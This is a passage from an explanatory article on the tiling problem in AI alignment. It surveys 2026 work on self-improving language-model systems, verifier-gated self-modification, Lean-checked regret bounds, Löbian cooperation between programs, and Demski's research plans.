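This may reasonably describe people, who often know something without knowing that they know it, but it is less useful for the agents in the tiling problem. If an agent's knowledge consists of what it can prove in a theory like Peano arithmetic, the third condition is a theorem about that theory, so a designer cannot choose to leave it out.

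### Self-improving systems and machine-checked proofs in 2026

By 2026, programmers had built language-model systems that rewrite parts of their own code, though none of these systems proves that its rewrites are safe. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews such systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after Schmidhuber's design but tests its changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help. Zhang and colleagues found that such systems still depend on measures of success that people choose. They also proved that no general method can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement.

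*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concerns systems that accept a change to themselves only after a verifier approves it. It constructs self-referring programs for which this check fails, and argues that no better measure of performance would fix this. It proposes restricting the system to a finite set of possible changes and limiting the time for evaluating each. Steinhardt recommended a similar approach to MIRI in 2013. The proposal is also open to Fallenstein's earlier objection that the first agent in a long chain cannot list the changes its distant successors will consider.

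Researchers also began to check related mathematics by computer. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) proves limits on how much an agent loses, compared with a standard alternative, when it repeatedly changes itself using imperfect tests of those changes. In its worked examples, the loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They do not address whether the agent would want to keep its own design, so this is not a tiling theorem.

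The machine-checked result closest to tiling is about cooperation. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have checked by computer the argument that two programs will cooperate if each looks for a proof that the other will. Because a real program can search only for proofs up to some length, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which limits proof length. Two copies of a suitable program find the proof and cooperate if their search limit is high enough.

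Demski still expects reasoning of this kind to matter when AI systems have to cooperate, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a result of Payor's. Payor describes its idea as cooperating when you can prove the others would cooperate *if you did*. He finds this a more natural model of a choice than one that depends on Löb's theorem. By 2026 he was working mainly on a new programming language for proofs, partly to help AI write software that a computer can verify.

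AI tools had not always been much help with tiling itself, and Demski remarked that they confabulated proofs in this area. A proof checker solves that problem by rejecting any step that does not follow. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof checker Lean. Anthropic reported that the agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, and that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

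No AI-assisted tiling theorem appears to have followed by early December 2026. Researchers are still looking for the right statement of a tiling theorem. A computer could check that the conclusion of *Understanding Trust* follows from its assumptions, but not whether a real agent could ever have the faith that step 3 requires. Demski thought he had set out several smaller goals that people could approach as ordinary mathematics, and AI may be able to help with those. He also thought new tiling theorems would need new ideas, which take philosophical skill to find.

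In his plans for 2026, Demski returns to agents that update their beliefs. His mentor profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors. One stands for the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other for the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.
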